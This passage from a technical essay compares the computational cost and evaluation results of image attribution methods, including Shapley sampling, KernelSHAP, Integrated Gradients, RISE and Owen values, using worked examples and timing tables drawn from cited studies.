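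m = 2 · ln(2/δ) / ε²

orderings keep the error for a given variable below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. An error below 0.05 with 95% certainty takes 2,952 orderings, regardless of how large the network is or how many variables there are. This is a worst-case figure. With the spread in the dog example, about 13 orderings would do.

Computing the Shapley value of one region takes two evaluations per ordering, one just before the region appears and one just after. The number of evaluations needed for that value doesn't depend on how many other regions there are. Premise 2, that the number of evaluations grows with the number of variables, applies once the user wants a complete map.

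The guarantee is of little use for individual pixels. The attributions of all pixels add up to at most 1, so the average pixel gets no more than 0.00002, and an error of 0.05 is about 2,500 times as large. Actual errors would be much smaller than 0.05 because a single pixel usually changes the output very little, but the attributions being estimated are also much smaller than 0.05.

### KernelSHAP

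KernelSHAP estimates all Shapley values together by fitting a linear model, much as LIME does:

1. Draw a set of random coalitions, run the network on each, and also run it on the fully visible and the fully hidden image.
2. Give each coalition the weight 1 / (C · |S| · (d − |S|)), where C is the number of coalitions of the same size.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which variables are visible, and require it to match the fully visible and fully hidden images exactly. Its coefficients are the estimates.

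With these weights, a fit to all the coalitions gives the exact Shapley values. The dog example shows how this works. With three regions, all the weights are equal, and step 3 fixes the model's output for the two extreme images. A coalition of one region gives that region's contribution when it appears first, and a coalition of two gives the missing region's contribution when it appears last. The fit pulls each coefficient towards the average of these two contributions, which is 0.60 for the head, 0.155 for the body and 0.005 for the sky. These averages add up to 0.76, but the coefficients have to add up to 0.88, so the fit adds 0.04 to each, which gives 0.64, 0.195 and 0.045 as before.

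KernelSHAP's weights also avoid the fault that made LIME unstable. Like LIME, KernelSHAP gives a tiny weight to each coalition that hides half the variables, but there are so many such coalitions that their combined weight still matters. With 196 patches, the coalitions of 98 patches together have about a fiftieth of the total weight of the single-patch coalitions.

The fit has d − 1 free coefficients, so it needs at least d − 1 coalitions plus the two extreme images, or d + 1 evaluations in total, the same as one ordering in permutation sampling. At this minimum, however, the fit attributes every interaction between variables to the effects of single variables. Fumagalli and colleagues use about ten evaluations per coefficient in their own regression to keep the result stable. At that rate, 196 patches require about 1,960 evaluations and pixels about 500,000, almost the same as ten orderings.

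The regression also becomes large. The usual way to solve it uses a d × d matrix, which has 38,416 entries for 196 patches and 2.5 billion for pixels. At eight bytes per entry, the pixel matrix takes up about 20 GB. A large server can handle this, and running ResNet-50 on the coalitions would still take more arithmetic than the regression, but permutation sampling avoids the extra memory use.

### Averaging over background images

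All these counts assume one fixed replacement for hidden pixels, such as grey. Since the choice of replacement affects the map, many users average over several replacements instead. They take a set of background images from the dataset, fill the hidden regions from each of them in turn, and average the network's outputs:

v(S) = (1/B) · Σ_b f(x on S, z_b elsewhere)

Here x is the image being explained and z₁ to z_B are the background images. Marzouk and colleagues compare definitions of v and report that KernelSHAP typically computes this kind of average. Each coalition then takes B model evaluations instead of one. With 50 background images, ten orderings take 98,500 evaluations for 196 patches and about 25 million for individual pixels.

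This multiplication is partly avoidable. The Shapley values for an average of several games are the averages of the Shapley values for each game, so permutation sampling can use one new randomly drawn background image for each ordering. Each ordering then still takes d + 1 evaluations, and the estimate is correct on average, but it is noisier because the backgrounds now vary between orderings too.

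Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, describe a variant that seems to need less computation. They divided a photograph of a brown bear into 247 regions and filled hidden regions with "the average of 50 randomly selected images". If they averaged the images first, each coalition took only one evaluation. But a network's output for an average image generally differs from the average of its outputs for the individual images. An average of 50 unrelated photographs is also blurry and nearly uniform, so the method is similar to grey masking.

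Even so, collecting 1,000 samples took them roughly an hour on a supercomputer with Nvidia A100 graphics processors. They used 50,000 samples for the bear, which at that rate would take about 50 hours. Running the network separately on 50 background images would have taken 50 times as long.

Ordinary Shapley values would have required far fewer evaluations, though. Czarnecki and colleagues also estimated how much each pair of regions contributes jointly, because they wanted to select ten regions that don't all make the same contribution. Their algorithm, as written, needs about 30,000 evaluations per ordering to estimate these joint contributions, compared with 248 for the Shapley values alone.

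### Getting more out of each evaluation

Researchers have recently tried to reduce the number of evaluations. Owen values do this by keeping predefined groups of variables together, and FastSHAP does it by training a second network to output the attributions. The estimators below are meant to extract more information from each evaluation without changing the variables or the definition of the Shapley value.

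Most of them use *paired sampling*, which evaluates each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the variables it leaves out. Researchers already knew that this helps, and Fumagalli and colleagues explain why. Any v is the sum of an *even* part, which gives a coalition and its complement the same value, and an *odd* part, which gives them opposite values. In the even part, whatever a variable i adds when it joins S, it takes away when it joins the complement of S ∪ {i}. These two contributions have the same weight in the Shapley formula and cancel, so only the odd part affects the Shapley values. Paired sampling separates the two parts and keeps the even part from affecting the estimate.

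The estimators differ in what they fit to the outputs:

- Leverage SHAP fits the same linear model as KernelSHAP, but draws coalitions of every size equally often.
- PolySHAP adds terms for combinations of variables, so that the model can represent interactions. With 196 patches, there are already 19,110 pairs and more than 1.2 million triples.
- OddSHAP first fits an ensemble of decision trees to find the combinations that matter most. It then fits a regression with only those of odd size, since even-sized ones belong to the even part.
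- RegressionMSR uses the Shapley values of a tree ensemble and corrects them with the errors that the trees leave.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared them on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They divided each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid and allowed 1,705 evaluations:

| Estimator | Mean squared error | Typical error per region |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00012 | 0.011 |
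| PolySHAP (up to triples) | 0.000038 | 0.006 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 | 0.006 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.004 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000010 | 0.003 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. When an estimate is an average of random samples, its mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so permutation sampling would need about nine times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP and 12 times as many to match RegressionMSR.

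These gains are useful, but they were measured with about 100 evaluations per region. At that ratio, 196 patches would require about 20,000 evaluations, and individual pixels about 5 million. OddSHAP also needs more than ten evaluations per variable to fit any interactions; otherwise it returns the tree ensemble's estimate.

The gains were often larger on tabular data. For a crime dataset with 101 variables, OddSHAP's squared error was about a twentieth of permutation sampling's. Gains that large may not carry over to images, because the tabular models were themselves ensembles of decision trees. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions among five or more variables hardly matter in those models but do matter in deep networks. FFD-RD, a competing method that assumes such interactions are zero, had the lowest error of all on a cancer dataset with 30 variables, but its error on the vision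 transformer was more than four times that of permutation sampling.

### Choosing coalitions one at a time

All the estimators so far fix in advance how they draw coalitions. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses earlier results to choose the next one. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for untried coalitions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then evaluates the coalition expected to reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values the most, updates the Gaussian process and repeats. With budgets of up to 512 evaluations, it was almost always at least as accurate as KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, permutation sampling and RegressionMSR, including on three image tests.

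ShaplEIG takes a long time to choose which evaluations to run. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single ShaplEIG run with 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours, or about 40 seconds per evaluation. That may be acceptable when each evaluation requires retraining a model, but not when it only requires running an image classifier once.

Their successor method, ShapleyOG, models only the odd part and refits the Gaussian process only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. These changes made it 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, with a squared error only 3% higher on average. Across 14 tests on images, text and tables, it reached the same accuracy as the best competitor, OddSHAP, with up to about half as many evaluations. It also took less total computing time than all competitors when each evaluation took a tenth of a second or more, but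 OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner when each took a hundredth of a second. Careful selection of coalitions may therefore not help with a fast image classifier, which could evaluate more coalitions in the same time.

The results on images were also less uniform than the overall figures. ShapleyOG almost always ranked first among the seven estimators on a small ResNet with 14 superpixels. With 16 regions on DINOv2, another vision network, its average rank was between 1.8 and 2.5, depending on the budget.

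All the image tests of ShapleyOG have 14 to 16 variables, few enough to evaluate every coalition and compare the estimates with the exact Shapley values. These tests are also unusually easy, because the largest budget, 8,192 evaluations, covers half of all coalitions for 14 variables and an eighth for 16. With 196 patches, no feasible budget would cover a noticeable fraction. A map with 16 regions is also very coarse, since each region of a 4 by 4 grid on a 224 by 224 image is 56 pixels wide. Computing such a map exactly takes only 65,536 evaluations, twice the number of masks that Brunke and colleagues used for a single RISE map.

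The tests therefore do not show how well these estimators work on images with 50 or 200 regions, where people would need them. The tests with more than 20 variables use tables, and the largest, with 1,024 variables, does not use images either. Rundel and colleagues say it is an open question whether ShapleyOG keeps its advantage with very large budgets and very many variables. Testing this on images would require a different reference for the correct answer, such as a very long run of permutation sampling.

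## The cost of one evaluation and the advantage of gradients

The methods described so far need anything from a few hundred evaluations, for a coarse occlusion map, to about 500,000, for ten random orderings of single pixels. Premise 3 says that each evaluation of a deep network is expensive. How long N evaluations take depends on the network and on how many images the hardware can process together:

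T = N · t / b

Here t is the time the network needs for one image on its own, and b is the saving from *batching*, which means running many images at once. A graphics processor can do thousands of multiplications at the same time, and a single small image leaves much of that capacity idle. RISE and KernelSHAP can batch their masked images easily because no mask depends on the result of another. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Less is More* that batching saves time but not necessarily money, since a company that sells access to its model may charge for every evaluation.

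### How a backward pass finds every derivative at once

Gradient-based methods avoid most of these evaluations. The simplest one, Saliency, takes the derivative of a category's score with respect to each of the 150,528 numbers in the image. The size of each derivative is that number's attribution.

Someone who can only run the network could estimate these derivatives by *finite differences*, which means changing one number xᵢ by a small amount θ and measuring how much the output moves:

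∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x with xᵢ + θ) − f(x)] / θ

This takes one evaluation of the original image and one more for each number, or 150,529 in total. The estimates are also inexact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains that a small θ magnifies rounding errors, while a large θ makes the approximation worse.

A backward pass computes the derivatives directly and shares the work between them. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1:

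h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ = 5

h₂ = x₂ − x₁ = −2

s = 4 · max(0, h₁) + 7 · max(0, h₂) = 20

The backward pass starts from the score s and works towards the inputs:

1. A small increase in h₁ raises s by four times as much, so the derivative for h₁ is 4. A small change in h₂ has no effect, because max(0, h₂) stays at zero, so the derivative for h₂ is 0.
2. The input x₁ enters h₁ with weight 2 and h₂ with weight −1. Its derivative is 4 · 2 + 0 · (−1) = 8.
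3. The input x₂ enters h₁ with weight −1 and h₂ with weight 1. Its derivative is 4 · (−1) + 0 · 1 = −4.

The derivatives for both inputs reuse the results of step 1, whereas finite differences would run the whole network again for each input. The difference in computation grows with the number of inputs. In a layer where every input connects to every output, the forward and backward passes each multiply by every weight once. Convolutional layers use each weight at many positions, but the two passes still need about the same number of multiplications. The backward pass therefore takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, however many derivatives it produces.

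*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the Baur-Strassen theorem, a general result that computing the gradient of a function with one output takes at most a constant times as much computation as the function itself. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts this constant at about 4 to 5 in many cases. Dividing the running times that Chen and colleagues report for nine image networks by the number of passes gives a similar figure, with a forward and a backward pass together taking 2.7 to 4.9 times as long as a forward pass alone.

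The theorem applies to one output at a time, so explaining the scores for all 1,000 categories would take 1,000 backward passes. RISE could explain all of them with the same set of masked images, because every forward pass outputs every score. This rarely matters, since most users want only one or two categories explained.

### What a gradient requires and what it misses

The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, so the software has to keep them in memory. Software that runs only the forward pass can discard most of them as it goes. The 802,816 outputs of ResNet-50's first layer take up 3.2 MB at four bytes each, or 321 MB for a batch of 100 images. In the worst case, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of operations. Software can use less memory by storing only some of the activations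 and recomputing the others during the backward pass, but this takes extra time.

The need for access to the network's weights is the more serious restriction, because the backward pass multiplies by them. If a vendor's product returns only outputs, finite differences could still estimate the gradient in principle. But if it reports probabilities to two decimal places, changing one pixel slightly will almost never change the reported number.

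A derivative also answers a different question from masking. It describes the effect of a very small change, while masking removes something entirely. Suppose a score rises with the amount x of some visible feature until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1:

f(x) = min(x, 1)

For an image with x = 2, the derivative is zero because slightly more or less of the feature doesn't change the score. Removing the feature, however, lowers the score from 1 to 0. Because of this *saturation*, a plain gradient can miss the evidence that made the network confident. But a plain gradient doesn't require anyone to choose what replaces hidden pixels.

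### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients addresses saturation by measuring the gradient at several points between a baseline image x′, often plain black, and the image being explained:

1. Create m images that change in equal steps from the baseline to the original.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on each.
3. Average the m derivatives for each input number and multiply the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

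In the saturation example, the baseline is x′ = 0. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which matches the result of removing the feature. With enough steps, the attributions add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline. The user again has to choose a replacement image, and the choice affects the result.

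Integrated Gradients repeats the forward and backward passes m times. With the 80 steps that Chen and colleagues use, and the measured ratio of 2.7 to 4.9, it takes about as much compute as 220 to 390 evaluations. Koenen and Wright describe local model-specific methods as needing one forward and one backward pass, which therefore doesn't fit Integrated Gradients.

The computation a gradient method needs doesn't depend on the number of input variables, so it has an advantage over hiding parts of the input only when the map is fine enough. Hiding each cell of a 7 by 7 grid once takes 50 evaluations, including one of the original image, which is less computation than 80 steps of Integrated Gradients. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) reports such a case for time series, which are much smaller inputs than photographs. A plain gradient took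 as long as about 2.5 forward passes, occlusion 46 and Integrated Gradients 91.

### Running times on larger networks

Chen and colleagues timed explanation methods on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics processor and kept the number of passes the same for every network. RISE had 500 masks, KernelSHAP had 1,000 evaluations and Integrated Gradients had 80 steps. Besides ordinary classifiers, they tested CLIP, ImageBind and LanguageBind, which compare images with text descriptions. The times are in seconds per image:

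| Network | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | RISE | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP relative to gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 2.2 | 25 times |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.10 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 46 times |
| ImageBind | 0.13 | 5.1 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 187 times |
| LanguageBind | 0.40 | 29.1 | 67.5 | 138.6 | 345 times |

KernelSHAP's time rose 63-fold from ResNet-101 to LanguageBind, but the plain gradient's rose less than fivefold. Batching explains most of this difference. On ResNet-101, a forward and a backward pass took 0.087 seconds for a single image, but only 0.0075 seconds as one of the 80 steps of Integrated Gradients. Batching, and spreading any fixed start-up time over the 80 steps, made each pair of passes about 12 times faster. The speedup was 5-fold on CLIP, 2-fold on ImageBind and only 1.1-fold on LanguageBind, presumably because a single image already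 keeps the processor busy with that model. Without a speedup from batching, KernelSHAP's 1,000 evaluations should take about 350 times as long as a gradient, which takes roughly as long as three evaluations. Chen and colleagues measured a similar ratio, 345.

The budgets in this comparison are small. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks for RISE on ResNet-50, and Brunke and colleagues found that even 32,768 were often too few. At the speed of RISE in the table, larger budgets would take:

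| Evaluations | ResNet-101 | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (RISE's budget for ResNet-50) | 13 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 50,176 (each pixel position once) | 84 seconds | 1.9 hours |
| 501,770 (ten orderings of pixel positions) | 14 minutes | 19 hours |

Premise 3 is therefore weak for explaining a single prediction by an ordinary classifier, since 13 seconds is a tolerable wait. It is much stronger for large networks. It also matters for large sets of images, because 50,000 images at 13 seconds each would take more than a week, while plain gradients would take a little over an hour.

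Methods that use a network's internals can still be slow, because running time depends more on the number of passes through the network than on whether a method is model-agnostic. Chen and colleagues also timed iGOS++, which uses gradients to search for the best mask. On ResNet-101, it needed about 14,300 forward and 1,600 backward passes and took 20 seconds, nine times as long as KernelSHAP. In *Fusion-CAM* (2026), Score-CAM took 4.0 seconds per ImageNet photograph and Grad-CAM took 0.028 seconds. Both use the network's activations, but Score-CAM turns them into masks and runs the network on each masked image, while Grad-CAM needs one backward pass.

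*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) timed explanation methods on ResNet18 and ResNet101, using an RTX 4080. ResNet101 needs roughly four times as many operations as ResNet18. From the smaller network to the larger, Occlusion rose from 36 to 123 seconds per image and RISE from 2.8 to 10.3 seconds, almost in proportion to the operations. Integrated Gradients and SHAP only about doubled, from 0.56 to 1.21 seconds and from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds respectively.

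### Running times on larger images

Zhou and colleagues also varied the size of the image, using ResNet50 throughout. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 64 times as many pixels as one of 32 by 32:

| Method | 32 × 32 | 256 × 256 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 s | 1.32 s | 2.5 times |
| SHAP | 1.64 s | 4.19 s | 2.6 times |
| RISE | 1.15 s | 6.42 s | 5.6 times |
| Occlusion | 1.03 s | 92.62 s | 90 times |

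They write that SHAP's time "grows exponentially" with the number of pixels and attribute this to the 2^|N| coalitions in the Shapley formula, where |N| is the number of pixels. But in their measurements, the time grew far more slowly than the number of pixels. If it doubled with every additional pixel, going from 1,024 to 1,025 pixels would have the same effect as going from ResNet18 to ResNet101. No one could have evaluated all the coalitions even for the smallest image, because their number has 309 digits.

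A cap on the number of evaluations would explain the figures. If SHAP runs the same number for every image size, its running time grows only because each evaluation takes longer. Integrated Gradients normally uses a fixed number of steps, and its running time grew by almost the same factor. Zhou and colleagues don't state how many evaluations SHAP ran, so this is an inference.

Capping the number of evaluations doesn't solve the problem in premise 2. As the image grows, each pixel gets a smaller share of the information, so the map must become noisier or coarser, which running time alone doesn't show. Occlusion, by contrast, uses more evaluations on a larger image because its window visits more positions, unless the user also enlarges the stride. Its 90-fold growth is what we would expect if the number of positions rose roughly in proportion to the number of pixels and each evaluation became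 slightly slower.

### Whether slower methods find the object better

Nishankar and colleagues timed their 13 methods on eight networks, using photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They also tested localization with the *pointing game*. A map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a rectangle drawn tightly around the object. The table gives the mean time per explanation and the share of hits, averaged over the eight networks:

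| Method | Time | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 21 ms | 0.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 27 ms | 0.88 |
| Saliency | 32 ms | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 480 ms | 0.77 |
| RISE | 670 ms | 0.78 |
| LIME | 1.5 s | 0.87 |
| Occlusion | 11.0 s | 0.84 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed on several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM takes derivatives with respect to the activations of a late layer, which in ResNet-50 form a 7 by 7 grid with many channels. It averages the derivatives in each channel, sums the channels weighted by these averages, and sets negative values in the result to zero. It then enlarges this coarse map to the size of the image.

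All three masking methods were slower than the plain gradient but did better on average. However, SmoothGrad matched LIME in about a seventieth of the time and beat occlusion, which took over 500 times as long. For 1,000 photographs and one network, occlusion would need about three hours and SmoothGrad 21 seconds. The smallest times don't measure computation exactly. SmoothGrad was recorded as faster than Saliency, though it should take longer because it runs the network on several copies of each image. Nishankar and colleagues also don't state how many masks RISE used, so its 0.67 seconds can't be compared directly with its time in other studies.

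The pointing game is an easy test because the rectangles cover 59% of the image on average, and a randomly chosen pixel scored a hit 61% of the time. It also ignores all but one pixel of the map. With only eight networks, the statistical test distinguished the top-ranked SmoothGrad from Saliency and from Input×Gradient, a similar method, but not from any masking method. The results therefore show no clear gain from the slower methods, but they don't prove that the faster ones are better.

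A stricter version, the *energy-based pointing game*, measures what share of a map's total score falls on the object. Nishankar and colleagues applied it only to gradient-based methods and found no score above 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a random map. Zhou and colleagues included masking methods in their test with ResNet50, where SHAP scored 0.57, Integrated Gradients 0.50, occlusion 0.47 and RISE 0.27. SHAP took about three times as long as Integrated Gradients to score slightly higher, while occlusion took 70 times as long and scored slightly lower.

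RISE may score low partly because it gives high values even to regions that hardly matter, such as the sky in the dog example. These values spread the total over the whole image, though they don't affect which pixel has the highest value.

Both versions of the test also assume that the network relies on the object. If a classifier recognizes a boat by the water around it, an accurate map should highlight the water, but both versions would count that as an error.

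### Insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE, test an explanation against the network itself rather than against a person's outline of the object. Deletion hides pixels from most to least important and records how the network's score for the category falls. Insertion starts from a blank image and reveals pixels in the same order. Each result is the average height of the category-score curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

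The dog example has three regions, and the Shapley values rank them as head, body, sky. Revealing them in that order raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.62, 0.89 and 0.90. If the regions are equally large, the average height of the curve is

(0.02/2 + 0.62 + 0.89 + 0.90/2) / 3 = 0.66

Hiding them in the same order lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.02 and 0.02, for a deletion score of 0.26. With the reverse ranking, the two scores swap, because revealing the most important pixels first produces the same images as hiding the least important ones first, a general relation given in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022). Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so the constant background in RISE's maps does not affect them.

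Chen and colleagues ran both tests on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network, replacing hidden pixels with black. Averaged over their nine networks, the results are:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| RISE | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| LIMA | 0.65 | 0.08 |

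RISE beat the plain gradient on insertion for all nine networks, often by a wide margin. On ResNet-101, for example, it scored 0.49 against 0.26. It also beat Integrated Gradients on insertion for eight of the nine. On deletion, however, Integrated Gradients beat RISE for all nine and took less than four-fifths as long on each. KernelSHAP used twice as many evaluations as RISE but had worse average scores on both insertion and deletion, so extra computation didn't guarantee a better score even among masking methods.

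LIMA, Chen and colleagues' own masking method, did best on both the insertion and deletion tests. It divides the image into 49 regions and repeatedly picks the one that most improves an objective. The objective mainly rewards regions that the network recognizes when they are revealed and whose removal makes the rest of the image hard to recognize. These tests measure almost the same things, so LIMA's design gives it an advantage on them. LIMA takes up to 1,660 evaluations, or 5 seconds on ResNet-101 and 199 seconds on LanguageBind.

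More computation did not always improve LIMA's results. In a separate test on ImageBind, a complete search took 32 seconds instead of 20 and raised the insertion score from 0.75 to 0.81. But dividing the image into 100 regions instead of 49 increased the time from 20 to 158 seconds and left the insertion score at 0.75.

### Why insertion may favour masking methods

The insertion test shows the network partly hidden images, and RISE builds its maps from the network's scores for such images. Early in the test, the images usually resemble RISE's masks, with a few large patches visible and the rest blank. A plain gradient often gives its highest scores to scattered pixels. Revealing those first produces coloured specks on a black background, which a network may fail to recognize even if each pixel matters in the full photograph.

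*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested the effect of grid coarseness with HSIC, a masking method with an adjustable grid size. As the grid became finer, the insertion score fell from 0.40 to 0.34, while the deletion score improved slightly, from 0.097 to 0.090. The paper concludes that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones, and that this explains RISE's success on insertion.

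Some of Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but coarseness alone can't account for all the differences. Grad-ECLIP, a method designed for CLIP that uses gradients and internal activations, scored 0.48 on insertion, compared with 0.53 for RISE and 0.19 for the plain gradient. It was 44 times as fast as RISE and did better on deletion. On bird photographs, Grad-CAM's coarse maps scored 0.722 on insertion and RISE's scored 0.719. On celebrity faces, however, Grad-CAM scored only 0.37, below both RISE and the plain gradient. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) also found that occlusion did very well on insertion, while Grad-CAM did relatively better on deletion.

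Both tests also share the problem of choosing what to replace hidden pixels with. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, warn that black squares create sharp edges, which the network may mistake for features of some category. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) notes that masking can reveal information about the category, for example when the outline of a removed bird remains visible. Because the ranking of methods can depend on the replacement, *MambaLIFT* (2026) repeats its deletion test with blurred pixels instead of the average colour.

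*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that random masks could change a network's prediction even when most of the image remained recognizable, and that tests of this kind often failed to separate established explanation methods from random maps. A large difference on insertion, such as RISE's lead over the plain gradient, is therefore easier to trust than a small one, but RISE may still not describe the network's behaviour on the original photograph more accurately.

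One remedy is to retrain the network on images with the selected pixels removed, so that such images are no longer outside its training data. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes this approach, called Remove and Retrain, but retraining takes a lot of computation, and the network being tested is no longer the original one.

*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, 2024) instead replaces the hidden pixels with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to alter the network's output. By this measure, SmoothGrad was the best of 16 kinds of map. But such perturbations usually come from the network's own gradients, so this test may favour gradient-based methods, much as insertion may favour masking.

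## Replacing pixels with regions

Most people who use masking methods score regions rather than pixels, which reduces the number of evaluations. Ten random orderings of 50 regions take 510 evaluations, compared with about 500,000 for single pixels. Neighbouring pixels also often carry the same information, so hiding one barely changes the model's output. Using regions helps with this problem, which more computation can't solve.

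### Ten interchangeable pixels

Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of ten neighbouring pixels is visible, and 0 if all ten are hidden. Occluding one pixel at a time gives each pixel a score of zero, because the other nine keep the output at 1. Random masks that hide each pixel with probability one half do little better, since revealing a pixel changes the output only if the other nine are hidden, which happens in one mask out of 512.

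Each of the ten pixels has a Shapley value of one tenth, because only the first pixel to appear changes the output and each is equally likely to come first. Treating all ten as a single variable gives that variable a score of 1 and takes only two evaluations.

Zhou and colleagues argue that Shapley values fail on groups like this one because of the *dummy axiom*, which gives a value of zero to any variable that never changes the output. In a convolutional network, they write, a pixel's neighbours can absorb its influence entirely. They conclude that the axiom wrongly gives a value near zero to every pixel in a group that matters as a whole.

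The example contradicts this, since each pixel gets 0.1. The axiom applies only to variables that have no effect in any coalition, including the empty one, and each of the ten pixels has an effect when it is revealed first. A group that matters can't consist entirely of pixels with no effect, because if revealing the pixels one at a time never changes the output, revealing all of them doesn't change it either.

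The claim holds for occlusion and nearly holds for the random masks. It is also partly right about Shapley values in large groups. Each of a thousand interchangeable pixels would get 0.001, and sampling errors could easily hide values that small, although the exact values would still add up to 1.

### Grids, superpixels and learned segmentation

The simplest regions are the squares of a grid, which ignore what the image shows and often cut through objects. Superpixels follow the colours instead. A standard algorithm for making them, SLIC, spreads K centres evenly over the image, assigns each pixel to the closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, give the distance between a pixel and a centre as

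D = √( (d_c / w_c)² + (d_s / w_s)² )

Here d_c is the difference in colour and d_s is the distance within the image. The scale w_s is √(N/K) for an image of N pixels, or about 32 pixels for 50 superpixels on a 224 by 224 image. The user sets w_c. A small value makes the superpixels follow colour edges closely, and a large one makes them look more like grid squares.

A third option is Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects and their parts in any photograph. Its regions come closest to things a person would name, but the user can't choose in advance how many regions it produces.

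The choice of regions changes the explanation, even if everything else stays the same. Hartley and colleagues ran LIME with 50 superpixels on ImageNet photographs and changed only how SLIC formed them. In one version, they added the network's own gradients to the distance formula, and in another they used gradients in place of colour. The deletion scores, where lower is better, were:

| Superpixels based on | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
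|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| Colour and gradients | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Gradients | 0.082 | 0.099 |

This suggests that colour boundaries often don't match the areas the network relies on. But the improvement requires gradients, so this version of LIME is no longer model-agnostic, and someone who has gradients may not need LIME. SWAG, which Hartley and colleagues propose, averages the gradients within each superpixel. With gradient-based superpixels, it scored 0.095 on ResNet-50 and took 0.10 seconds, compared with 4.76 seconds for ordinary LIME.

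A poor division can do much more damage. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) ran KernelSHAP on ImageNet with two kinds of regions. The insertion score was 0.74 with 50 SLIC superpixels and 0.55 with a threshold that separates each image into light and dark areas.

Regions that look more meaningful to people don't always give better scores. When Chen and colleagues replaced LIMA's superpixels with regions from Segment Anything, the deletion score on CLIP worsened from 0.09 to 0.19. They blame regions that were too large and mixed helpful and harmful content. But the new regions worked better on photographs that CLIP had misclassified. Revealing at most a quarter of the image could raise the correct category's score to 0.64 on average, compared with 0.57 for superpixels.

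### Owen values

Several methods use a hierarchy of regions instead of a single division, with large regions containing smaller ones. Most of them rely on the *Owen value*, a variant of the Shapley value for variables that belong to groups. It averages a variable's contribution only over orderings in which the members of each group appear consecutively.

In the dog example, the head and the body form a natural group. Two of the six orderings, "head, sky, body" and "body, sky, head", separate them, so the Owen value leaves these out:

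| | Head | Body | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (six orderings) | 0.64 | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Owen value (four orderings) | 0.66 | 0.215 | 0.005 |

The sky loses most of its score because it makes a large contribution only when the dog's body is visible and the head is not. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether that case is worth considering. The Owen value measures something slightly different from the Shapley value, so more computation does not bring the two closer together.

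If the ten interchangeable pixels all form one group, the Owen value gives each pixel one tenth, as the Shapley value does. If the border between two groups leaves one pixel on one side and nine on the other, the lone pixel gets 1/2 and the others get 1/18 each, because each group comes first half the time. All ten affect the model's output in the same way, so the ninefold difference comes entirely from the grouping.

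Owen values need fewer evaluations because most coalitions never occur. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 50 variables, which have 2⁵⁰ coalitions. They divide the variables into two halves, each half into five sections, and each section into five variables. They then multiply the number of subsets at each level:

2² × 2⁵ × 2⁵ = 2¹² = 4,096

This figure is the right order of magnitude but not the exact number of evaluations. For any one variable, the other half is either entirely visible or entirely hidden (2 options), as is each of the four other sections in its own half (2⁴). The five variables in its own section can appear in any combination (2⁵), so the total is 2 × 16 × 32 = 1,024 evaluations. The ten sections share some of these coalitions, so a complete map of all 50 variables takes 9,724 evaluations. At 1,000 evaluations per second, the hierarchy reduces the time from 36,000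 years to about ten seconds.

### Halving the image

SHAP, a widely used software library for Shapley values, includes a *partition explainer* that applies this idea to images. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, derive the formula behind it. If a region T consists of two parts, T₁ and T₂, the value of a pixel i in T₁ is

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ · Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ · Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

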